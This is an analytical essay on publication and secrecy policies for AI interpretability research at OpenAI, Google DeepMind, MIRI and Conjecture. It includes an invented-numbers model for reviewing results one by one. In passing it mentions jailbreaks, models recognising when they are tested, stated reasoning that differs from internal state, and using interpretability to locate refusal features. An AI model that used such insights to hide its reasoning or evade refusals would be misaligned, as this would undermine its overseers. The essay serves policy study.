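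The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), came with the weights of every sparse model in its experiments, the circuits the team had isolated, and code for viewing them. The release gave competitors little commercial advantage. At a given size, a model with more zero weights is easier to interpret but less capable, and sparse models are inefficient to train, so a competitor who adopted the method would get a worse model for the same money. OpenAI hopes to overcome these limits by extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models or by finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models that could go into products. If it succeeds, the decision to release all the weights will be much harder.

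None of these three announcements discusses whether the work could help someone else build a more powerful model. OpenAI explains why understanding models would be good for safety, lists the limits of its results, and invites others to continue the work. Olah at least stated that danger and said what would change his mind.

### OpenAI's lab notebook

In December 2025 OpenAI opened a blog for alignment research that is too early, narrow or fast-moving for a full paper. The first post, *Hello World*, calls the blog a lab notebook and promises work that OpenAI would not otherwise have published. It argues that early feedback improves research and that "the entire field needs to make progress together". A footnote adds that studying safety empirically could help the world decide whether all developers should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself, which is similar to Anthropic's hope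 of sounding the alarm.

In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, an OpenAI researcher gave a more mundane reason why some work went unpublished. Speaking personally, the researcher described joining the alignment team that January and finding more safety research than expected, much of it too short or informal for the company's main blog and without another outlet. If that was typical, a good deal of OpenAI's silence came from lacking a suitable place to publish, rather than from concerns about danger or commercial secrets.

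The blog should help with that. It also makes the missing rule from 2022 more important, because it's easy to publish a quick post about an unfinished idea before anyone has thought hard about who else could use it. OpenAI doesn't describe any check for this in the opening post.

OpenAI has since changed how it describes its purpose. It issued new principles in April 2026, and its public policy agenda from that June (OpenAI, 2026) lists five of them, beginning with democratization, empowerment and universal prosperity. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes that the new principles strongly emphasize economic benefits and shift the focus from that of the Charter. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company hasn't publicly withdrawn its prediction about publishing.

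### Google DeepMind's tools for Gemma

Google DeepMind has given outsiders more to work with than OpenAI has. Alongside its commercial Gemini models, it makes a family of smaller, open-weight models called Gemma. In July 2024 its interpretability team released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2.

The collection covers every layer of the models with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and selected layers of one with 27 billion. It has over 400 autoencoders in its main release and over 2,000 counting variants, with more than 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024). Training it took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The Google DeepMind team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which *Gemma Scope* compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

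Lieberum and colleagues released their autoencoders mainly because they thought the cost of making a full set was limiting research outside industry. Universities could afford earlier interpretability methods, but not this one. They hoped outsiders would use the tools to tackle hallucinations, deception and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They chose a licence that lets anyone, including competitors, use, alter or sell the autoencoders as long as they give credit.

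Google DeepMind also says in the announcement that it aims to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". This helps Google as well as science, because researchers who learn the field on Gemma get used to Google's models, and what they find probably applies in part to Gemini.

The much larger Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, in both basic and chat versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of data and over a trillion weights in the trained tools. It describes the release as the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab, as far as the company knew. This time the company wanted outsiders to audit and debug AI agents, study refusals, and look for cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal state.

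The new collection also includes transcoders. An autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations, whereas a transcoder approximates what one part of a layer does to them, which makes it easier to trace a computation from step to step. The most ambitious type, the cross-layer transcoder, follows features across the whole network. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes these only for the two smallest models. If they are trained naively, the computing needed grows with the square of the number of layers, so a model twice as deep needs four times as much.

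McDougall and colleagues cut this to roughly double by adapting code from Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's autoencoder paper. The cross-layer design came from Anthropic. Nanda (2025) explained the DeepMind team's change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drawing on Anthropic's study of how Claude recognises tests. OpenAI's stated wish for every developer to use the best safety techniques therefore has some basis in practice, since the leading labs read one another's interpretability papers and reuse the code.

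### Sharing a disappointment

Between the two Gemma releases, the same team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they and much of the field had put a lot of effort into the technique without knowing how well it worked. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check the results against, so they tested autoencoders on a practical task and compared them with a simple alternative.

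The detectors had to identify prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful. The simple alternative was a linear probe, which learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples, adds up the weighted activations and flags a prompt if the total is high enough. The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The researchers also included some trick cases, such as a request that looked dangerous but only asked the model to repeat the text in capital letters.

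The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on the new prompts. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder lost information the probes needed.

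The autoencoders did help the team with one task, cleaning up the data before the comparison. They showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues thought they could have found these faults with simpler methods, given more time.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders because other researchers might benefit from them, even though they didn't suit a formal paper. The team suspected that the field was putting too much effort into autoencoders, and said it would give fundamental work on them a lower priority. A negative result like this can save other groups months of work, and seems unlikely to help anyone build a stronger model. Publishing it also went against the team's short-term interest, since its best-known product was Gemma Scope, a set of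 autoencoders released less than a year earlier. But the experiment used Gemma, so publishing it didn't expose any weakness in Gemini.

The team still finished Gemma Scope 2. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it acknowledged the change in priorities and said it hoped the community would find the tools useful anyway. ARENA, a training course for aspiring technical safety researchers, planned to switch its teaching material to the new models. A well-documented tool with known faults may be a good place for students to start.

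### The six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former scientists at the lab, according to *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025). Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) describes the new rules as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The rules were meant to stop competitors from benefiting. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider field.

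Nolan's summary and the reply as Nolan reports it leave unclear whether the rules covered interpretability, but they do seem to have covered some safety work. Nolan writes that the restrictions applied particularly to research that could expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques, and much safety research looks for weaknesses in products. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including papers with sensitive information about Gemini and some on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems.

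DeepMind's interpretability team kept publishing, but this doesn't show that it was exempt from review. Its main public tools and its negative results were about Gemma, so a review designed to protect Gemini would presumably let them through. A paper that found deception inside Gemini would be a better test, because it would expose a product's weakness while providing the kind of evidence that advocates of interpretability promise. The gap between McDougall and colleagues' paper, dated 16 September 2025, and the tools' release on 19 December is weak evidence that review caused a delay, since the team may have spent those three months finishing the software.

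The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* similarly complained that companies now keep research private that they might once have shared, which slows the spread of ideas. People who think AI is moving too fast could cite the same slowdown as a reason for secrecy. The complaint is a reason to publish safety research only if the ideas that spread are mostly about safety.

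Nolan's article also suggests that publishing helps labs recruit, because researchers like to work where they can publish. Neither company mentions this benefit in its announcements. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical hiring, found that by 2025–26 DeepMind was getting only 18.6% of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, down from 49% three years earlier. The firm thought the tighter publishing rules might have contributed, but current and former staff also blamed low morale, huge offers from rivals, and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public.

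Those departures also weaken the six-month embargo, which achieves little if one of a paper's authors joins a competitor before it ends. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI.

DeepMind's management also changed that August, when co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over operations. By then the lab had organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini. Nolan doesn't report any new publication rule, but interpretability research on the company's best models will be closer to its products than Gemma Scope was.

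### Why the best models are missing

Outsiders can run these tools on GPT-2, Gemma and small experimental models, but not on the internals of GPT-4 or Gemini. Only the GPT-4 autoencoder clearly fits a policy of releasing what is harmless and withholding what matters. OpenAI had no sparse version of a frontier model to withhold. Google DeepMind doesn't mention an equivalent of Gemma Scope for Gemini in its two announcements, and it may not have built one, given the resources it needed to cover Gemma.

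Gemma is also used for serious research. Google DeepMind explained why it wanted tools for larger models by citing a biology model with 27 billion weights that had helped discover a potential route to a cancer therapy. Gemma Scope 2 wasn't trained on that model, but it covers others of the same size.

Lieberum and colleagues say they concentrated on open models because tools for proprietary models are harder for other researchers to build on, and they cite Gao and colleagues' work as an example. A lab that cared only about helping outside researchers would also have chosen an open model.

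Still, that explains OpenAI's release of the GPT-2 tools better than its decision to withhold the GPT-4 tool, since uploading a file takes little effort even if few people can use it. OpenAI may have wanted to hide the model's dimensions from competitors. It may also have worried that a thief who obtained GPT-4's weights could use the tool to find the model's features, perhaps including those that make it refuse dangerous requests. Either concern would have been reason enough to withhold the tool, but the announcement mentions neither. DeepMind reportedly delays papers because of competition, but nobody has tied that to its choice of models for Gemma Scope.

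OpenAI could also have given people more access without releasing any weights. On Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the Gemma tools, anyone can type a sentence and see which features respond. Smith and colleagues mention this as a quick way to see that the features often don't match a crisp explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4 viewer has only stored examples, so outsiders can't test a feature's label on their own sentences. OpenAI conceded in 2024 that it had no good way to check whether its interpretations were valid, and letting outsiders look for cases where they fail would have been a start.

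## MIRI's case for keeping research private by default

The labs publish much of their safety research and hold some of it back. In November 2018 the nonprofit MIRI adopted a stricter policy, which it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most of MIRI's results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually decide to release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness in AI, a field where researchers routinely posted papers online before peer review.

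The rule put the burden of proof on release, whereas Anthropic's review weighs the benefits and risks of each paper without a stated default.

### What MIRI was keeping private

MIRI's private research was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, rather than interpretability work. MIRI wanted methods that would be just as widely applicable but that people could understand from the start. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the institute was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks", and he didn't expect the new methods to sort cat pictures soon. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic.

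The comparison between MIRI and the labs is limited because MIRI's results were years from practical use, if they were ever going to be usable. An interpretability paper describes the kind of network that every major developer already trains, so a competitor can try anything useful in it the same week.

MIRI had also stopped trying to change how other researchers worked, the goal that made publication essential to Olah's plan. It believed that most research motivated by AGI safety already served to draw people into the field, and that its own strength lay in the core technical problems. MIRI could therefore keep its research private partly because others were publishing theirs. Soares said he was explaining his thinking about the decision, not arguing that any rational person should adopt the same strategy.

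### Why MIRI expected secrecy to help

Most of MIRI's reasons were about speed. It considered AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe and didn't know how long humanity had to prepare. Writing for outsiders took time away from research.

MIRI also doubted that outsiders would gain much from its unfinished ideas. It called its aim "deconfusion", which means getting to the point where people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Soares's example was infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares thought there was little point in pressing an idea on people before it reached that stage. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of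 pages of notes, and most scientists could happily wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

The example also works against him, because Maxwell got to those equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes private, most scientists would have missed nothing at first, but Maxwell would not have had the work he built on. MIRI did invite outsiders who cared about the same problems to get in touch or apply for a job. That invitation helps only if the researchers who could build on MIRI's work already know it has something worth reading.

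In any case, this reason applies poorly to interpretability. Hardly anyone outside MIRI used logical induction, its method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. But many groups were training sparse autoencoders when Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with them, so even a rough account was useful.

Soares also thought privacy would help researchers focus, though he gave this reason less weight. Early scientific work has often come from people working alone or far from their colleagues, perhaps because they don't have to keep translating new ideas into everyone else's language. He compared this to startups that operate in secret until they have a product.

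Soares also argued, more unusually, that researchers who expect to publish start censoring their own thoughts. Many at MIRI knew that an insight about alignment might also help someone build a more powerful AI. They found themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered, and Soares suspected that these included most of the deep ideas MIRI was looking for. When MIRI held retreats where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely. With privacy as the default, they could have an idea, discuss it with colleagues, and worry about the risks only if someone wanted to publish it.

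These reports describe how people's own thinking felt to them, which is weak evidence that they were producing better research. But the problem also occurs outside MIRI. Commenting on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which links to the announcement, David Manheim recognised it from biosecurity, where experts avoid discussing some threats publicly in case they give someone ideas. He agreed that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss is a real drawback.

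### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

How much harm MIRI's results could do depended on what kind of insight it found. Soares used two analogies to explain this.

One was interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a calculation can introduce small rounding errors, and an ordinary program returns a single number without showing how far off it might be. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper limit instead. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03, and the program returns both limits, rounded outwards so that the true answer can't fall outside them. The method takes careful thought to work out, but it doesn't make any calculation faster, so publishing it helps people who need reliable answers but not those who only want speed. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, MIRI should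 spread them as widely as possible so that the people building powerful AI would adopt them.

The other analogy was probability theory, which was central to how people discovered machine learning. Researchers still use it to think about their algorithms, although it can't tell a cat from a dog on its own and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. Like probability theory, a theory of how to build AI that people can align might suggest new ways to make AI more powerful. In that case, Soares was much less sure that distributing the theory widely would do good.

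MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight it would find. Soares thought it might take five or ten years to see what ideas followed from a result, and concluded that MIRI should be prepared for very long delays before releasing anything.

Waiting helps only if the answer becomes clearer in the meantime. People found the uses of probability theory because many of them worked with it over centuries. A small team that keeps a theory to itself will find fewer of its consequences, good or bad, and could wait a decade without learning which analogy fits. But privacy keeps the choice open, since MIRI could publish later or share a result with a few trusted groups before releasing it to the public.

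Soares conceded that the danger was smaller if deep learning was already close to AGI, because a new theory of optimisation would then arrive too late to affect capabilities much. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about the timing, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) reports that most of them had answered an internal poll by late 2023, and that their median expectation was nine years. Such a short timeline somewhat weakens the case for hiding MIRI's foundational work, but it strengthens the case for hiding interpretability research, because interpretability insights are about the networks that would become AGI.

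### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares acknowledged that secrecy had drawbacks. MIRI expected to find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. It would get less feedback from visitors and outside scientists, and do less to speed up other people's research. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their money. Keeping secrets would also take administrative effort and strain relationships. The longer MIRI withheld a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

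MIRI planned to offset the recruitment problem and expected to accept most of the other drawbacks in full. It recruited partly through workshops for computer scientists. It ran eight in 2018, and by the following year one participant had joined full-time and four had taken internships, according to its 2018 review. MIRI judged that it could accept the harm to its funding because money had become less of a constraint. That judgement seems to have held up for a while, since the foundation Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million in 2020.

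People outside MIRI noticed a drawback for students that the announcement hadn't considered. Donald Hobson pointed out in a comment on Bensinger's post that some of the people who would make the breakthroughs weren't researchers yet. He added that they were reading MIRI's public work to see whether they could contribute, and that a student who joined five years later would ideally have been thinking along the right lines the whole time. A doctoral student planning a dissertation on related problems said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's private insights. Ben Pace found the policy sensible for an organisation wholly focused on research progress, but "a very bad strategy" for building a field.

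### Exceptions to the rule

MIRI made an exception to its policy for Evan Hubinger, who had written up Olah's views on interpretability and whom it hired a year after the announcement. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger (2019) explained that he and MIRI had agreed his research would remain public by default. Hubinger believed in working with the wider machine-learning community and planned to review his work for possible harm, then publish anything that didn't seem to pose a meaningful risk.

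A commenter on that post described a looser policy than the announcement suggests. They wrote that a research programme should be public, without a lot of bureaucracy, if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. The policy was meant to free researchers from pressure to decide too early. The commenter still worried that in machine learning, where careers depend on publishing, people would conclude too quickly that their own work was obviously safe.

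MIRI also published theoretical work on how to model agents and their reasoning. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) highlighted Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which is meant for reasoners who may not have considered the true explanation. MIRI warned that such publications weren't representative of its research as a whole.

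### Whether secrecy made the research faster

In 2018 Soares predicted that the policy would cause "a significant net speed-up" in MIRI's research. Outsiders can't easily check this because the research is private, but MIRI's own reports aren't encouraging.

The review of 2018 described progress on the private projects as steady and significant, but "significantly slower than we'd like", partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software. Late in 2019 MIRI again reported steady progress but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's strategy update that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. One reason was that they were moving too slowly. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that MIRI had made less concrete progress than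 it expected and was scaling the work back.

Soares didn't blame secrecy. He was unsure whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject, or the theory behind the work. Trying to replace the foundations of machine learning was always likely to fail, and it might have failed just as slowly if MIRI had published its research. Without a similar project that published everything, nobody can separate the effect of secrecy from the difficulty of the task.

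The policy also made MIRI's progress harder to judge. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI's published work would represent in 2018, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest. MIRI's review scored the results in five areas. Two matched the prediction and three fell short. Work on how agents model the world scored 1 against a predicted 3. But MIRI had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected, so the low scores are weak evidence of how much progress MIRI made overall. MIRI then stopped registering predictions because it couldn't foresee what it would disclose the next year.

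MIRI's experience during the pandemic gives a little support to the argument about focus. In 2020 it moved many of its researchers to shared houses in fairly rural areas, and they found that research felt faster, with shorter feedback cycles. The biggest change of direction that resulted was abandoning the private project. Quiet surroundings and constant contact with colleagues may well help researchers, but a team can have both and still publish.

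Some people who worked under MIRI's rules later concluded that secrecy had slowed them down. Abram Demski, who lost his position when MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team in 2024, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and that his impression was that this makes it significantly slower, "contrary to some views at MIRI". The secret work had also left him somewhat burned out, because it was never clear to him what would happen if MIRI found something good. He still thought some research, roughly the kind that makes AI dangerously capable, should stay private or even highly secret.

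*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) describes the year Kwa spent, from September 2022, on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. The team worked on a different project from the one that had failed. Its members could share their own ideas outside the group as they saw fit, but they needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the purpose of the project was to learn Soares's way of thinking, they could rarely tell their ideas from his. They mostly didn't share anything, since they would first have needed a long conversation about which insights came from which.

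Kwa thought this had been overly cautious. When the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI, he raised enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. This is quite direct evidence that secrecy can waste time, since an earlier conversation with one well-informed outsider could have saved months.

It also undermines the argument about freer thinking. MIRI had wanted researchers to speak openly inside the organisation and consider the risks only before telling outsiders. But in at least this case, worry about what was safe to share also limited discussion inside MIRI. Soares kept most of his detailed models from Kwa's team because they were close to ideas that could advance capabilities, and the team was supposed to make progress without them.

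In the comments on Kwa's account, Kwa later estimated the risk, guessing that there was a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking would be useful for advancing AI capabilities. If it was, there was perhaps a 15% chance that it would spread to the rest of the field if the team was careful, or 50% if its members talked to lots of people but didn't publish. Multiplying these gives a total risk of about 2% with care and 7.5% without. Kwa had once put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which triples both totals. All the numbers were very rough, but they show that the case for silence depended on a guess that nobody outside the group could check.

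Soares replied that he wasn't confident any of his ideas would work, since most ideas don't, but he thought some might speed up capabilities. He also said the agreement was that the team would rely on the judgement of Vivek Hebbar, a team member, rather than on his own, and that he had tried to tell them so. If that is right, the rules were stricter in practice than he intended. Another commenter had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people.

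Besides secrecy, Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, difficulty communicating with Soares, and a schedule in which they talked to him for about four hours a day one week in six and hardly at all in between. A teammate who joined later objected somewhat to the tone of Kwa's account. Even so, the available evidence suggests that the speed-up Soares predicted didn't happen, and that secrecy hurt at least one project.

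### MIRI after 2020

MIRI's priorities have changed so much that keeping research private by default now matters less to its work. In 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research. Bourgon explains that MIRI no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, so its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It also planned to communicate its research results better.

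By 2025, MIRI's recent output was mainly work by its technical governance team and a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a potential donor complained that MIRI had withheld most of its work and asked for a list of outputs and costs. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that people may overestimate how much MIRI had withheld for fear of accelerating AI. That fear was why MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years earlier, but its reason for not publishing full project lists was that it wanted the flexibility to try unusual things without justifying each one.

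Asked which projects had succeeded, Sabien named the book and the research of the Agent Foundations team, whose ideas had spread widely in the field. Both were public. Sabien said a large, speculative research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The comparison may be unfair, because a private success would be harder for Sabien to point to. But MIRI had argued in 2018 that it would reach the critical insights faster by keeping research private by default, and seven years later its employee was defending its record mostly with published work.

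### Soares on interpretability

MIRI's disappointing results don't settle whether interpretability research should be private. MIRI hoped secrecy would speed up its own work, but it could have been wrong about that and still right that some insights are too dangerous to spread. Soares (2023) made the second, narrower argument in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*.

Soares supported interpretability and thought it was one of the best kinds of alignment research that many people could advance in small steps. He didn't call for immediate secrecy. He guessed that the field wasn't close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that it needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. He also thought that people who wanted researchers to keep secrets should start with those openly trying to make AI more powerful.

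But he expected this to change. If interpretability research ever got good enough to make a real difference to humanity's chances, he thought, it would have led to serious improvements in capabilities and needed to go private before then. He accepted that publishing could in principle both bring AGI closer and improve the odds of surviving it, but suspected that in practice it wouldn't do both.

This is close to Olah's condition for becoming more cautious, except that Olah expected large safety benefits to come first. It has the same weakness, because in 2023 Soares was relying on researchers to notice when they were getting close to a dangerous insight, ideally before they published the paper that led to it. In 2018 he had argued that nobody could predict what a deep insight would lead to. Noticing may be easier in interpretability, because researchers can test whether an idea improves existing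 networks. Still, a lab whose model improves has a strong commercial reason to keep the result and use it, which is the opposite of what Soares wanted.

His preferred solution was a network of people from different organisations who would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. This would give members some of the feedback that MIRI's researchers had lacked. Including researchers from the leading labs would be awkward, though, because they have the best access to powerful models but work for companies whose business is to build stronger ones. The network would have to rely on their employers never asking for what they had learned, or exclude them and lose much of the field's expertise.

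One commenter imagined how researchers might run such a network, with nondisclosure agreements, a central list of trusted people and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter accepted that this would make research less efficient but had no better idea.

Another commenter thought Soares had underestimated the downside of privacy because he pictured interpretability as a search for a few big insights, which a small group might find in private. But interpretability also produces tools, and tools improve because many people use them, complain about them and make small repairs. Cars went through many changes to reach their present form, and neural network software libraries improved through thousands of minor contributions. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for good, widely used tools for looking inside models.

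That seems right about tools, and it makes a single rule for the whole field look too crude. Nobody outside Google could have found the faults in Gemma Scope if Google DeepMind had kept it private, but a general principle for designing better networks could do harm even if only one person read it. The commenter gave six months as an illustration, though, not an estimate, and the trade is worthwhile only if people use the tools to make models safer.

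### Conjecture's rules

The AI company Conjecture had already tried to set out rules for such secrecy in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covered information that could accelerate AI capabilities, some of which the company expected to find during its alignment research. It was partly meant to let organisations with similar rules talk to one another more freely.

Conjecture required every project to be secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while a private one could be shared with named groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation. Any new technical project that could conceivably lead to progress in capabilities had to start as secret. Making a private project public required the agreement of everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was still recruiting the outsiders, and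 Yudkowsky and Hubinger were among its examples. Anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including the company's leaders, would lose their job.

The rules covered even small hints, so staff couldn't reveal that Conjecture was interested in using a published technique to train networks faster, because that would draw attention to the technique. A coordinator, initially chief executive Connor Leahy, had access to every secret. *Information Hazard Policy*, another version of the rules on Conjecture's website, identifies the coordinator's successor by job title instead of by name.

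This is far more specific than Olah's brief description of Anthropic's review. An outsider can see who decides, what counts as dangerous and who must agree before publication, but not whether the company followed its rules.

Conjecture also explained why secrets should be few and closely held. If each person independently keeps every secret with probability *p*, then *n* people all do so with probability *p*ⁿ. With 30 people who are each 99% reliable, the chance that nothing leaks is 74%. It falls to 21% if they are 95% reliable, and to 4% if they are 90% reliable. Soares's network would have the same problem, and it would need many more than 30 members to replace open publication.

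Even those figures mainly concern people talking too freely. Conjecture designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to separate rules.

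## The case for deciding result by result

Conjecture and MIRI kept new work private unless they had a reason to release it, while Olah's plan depended on openness. Hobbhahn and Chan argued in 2023 that no single policy suits the whole field. They thought the decision to publish a result should depend on how much it helps alignment relative to capabilities, which varies greatly between interpretability papers. They recommended showing work with high capabilities potential only to a few trusted people at first, and publishing the rest widely.

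### Who should see a result

Hobbhahn and Chan begin with five benefits of publishing. Alignment is probably difficult enough to need many people combining different approaches, which is much harder to do in private. Newcomers can build on public papers, but they don't receive the documents that established researchers circulate among themselves. Publications also give people and organisations legitimacy with employers and funders, and make researchers outside alignment aware of the field. Finally, authors check their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it, and those readers give useful criticism.

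Some of these benefits don't need a large audience. Hobbhahn and Chan thought most of the direct help to alignment came from a fairly small community working on similar topics. They saw the other benefits as vaguer, such as building a field, or personal, such as getting citations. So they proposed that researchers choose among four ways to share a result: sending a private document to a trusted circle, posting on a specialist AI safety forum, uploading a paper to arXiv (where most AI researchers share their papers), or submitting it to a major conference. Each step brings more readers, and a larger share of them care mainly about making AI more powerful.

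Only the trusted circle is private, though. Anyone can read a forum post, and some posts spread far beyond the forum. Neel Nanda's study of grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples, circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Publishing on a forum instead of at a conference may mean fewer people notice a result, but a determined reader can still get it.

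Hobbhahn and Chan offered a rough guess about which results need care. Foundational insights carry the most risk because they can change how people design or train networks. Techniques for detecting something inside a model, such as probes, carry less risk, and finding one more circuit carries very little.

### Why a few decisions matter most

A lab can publish a withheld result later, but it can't take back a published one, because even if it could delete every copy, someone who remembered the method could reproduce the result.

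Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few research results to account for most of the good and most of the harm. For example, a breakthrough in understanding superposition could make language models far easier to interpret, but could also lead to architectures that need perhaps a tenth of the computing power. They thought a method for separating features stored in superposition, which is roughly what sparse autoencoders do, was less likely to have that effect than a deep insight into transformers. They warned that a lab that has published five minor results without harm still has little evidence about whether a major one is safe to publish.

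Deciding result by result can turn a net loss for safety into a net gain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 95% of results would each advance safety by 0.10 months and capabilities by 0.02 months if published, a net gain for safety of 0.08 months. The other 5% would each advance safety by 1 month and capabilities by 3, a net loss of 2 months. Publishing everything would then set safety back relative to capabilities by an average of 0.024 months per result (0.95 × 0.08 − 0.05 × 2 = −0.024). Withholding only the harmful 5% would move safety ahead by 0.076 months, averaged over all results.

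Real reviewers would publish some dangerous results and withhold some ordinary ones. If they withhold a share *c* of the dangerous results and a share *f* of the ordinary ones, the average becomes 0.076(1 − *f*) − 0.10(1 − *c*).

| Policy (invented figures) | Dangerous results withheld | Ordinary results withheld | Average effect on safety's position, months per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 0% | 0% | −0.024 |
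| Perfect review | 100% | 0% | +0.076 |
| Good review | 80% | 10% | +0.048 |
| Poor review | 50% | 20% | +0.011 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | −0.012 |
| Publish nothing | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Even the poor reviewers do better than a policy of publishing everything or nothing, but they lose most of the benefit of perfect review. The good reviewers also withhold a lot of harmless work. Out of 1,000 results, they would hold back 40 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about 70% of their rejections would be mistakes.

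With these figures, a reviewer should withhold any result with more than about a 4% chance of being dangerous. A result picked at random has a 5% chance, so a reviewer who can't tell which results are dangerous should publish none of them. If only 3% were dangerous, the same reviewer should publish them all. Nobody has measured the real share, so MIRI and the labs could both be reasoning correctly and still choose opposite defaults.

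Even perfect review would slow safety work, because the 5% of results withheld in the example would have provided about a third of the safety progress. That share follows from the numbers chosen, but Hobbhahn and Chan expected something similar in reality. They thought interpretability tools would probably help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much they helped alignment, so a reviewer looking for dangerous papers will often pick out the ones most valuable for alignment.

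A trusted circle can recover some of that value if it keeps the secret. Suppose its members get half the safety benefit of a dangerous result, or 0.5 months, and a leak does as much damage as publishing. Sharing is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 20%. By Conjecture's formula for keeping secrets, the circle can have at most 22 members if each is 99% reliable, or four if each is 95% reliable. A circle that small would get few of the five benefits.

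### What other researchers thought

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several alignment researchers for their views, and they disagreed widely.

Richard, who gave only a first name, favored publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work. Richard thought publication was a very minor concern compared with other things the field should worry about, and that objections to it therefore probably came from a moral rule against helping capabilities at all rather than from an estimate of the consequences.

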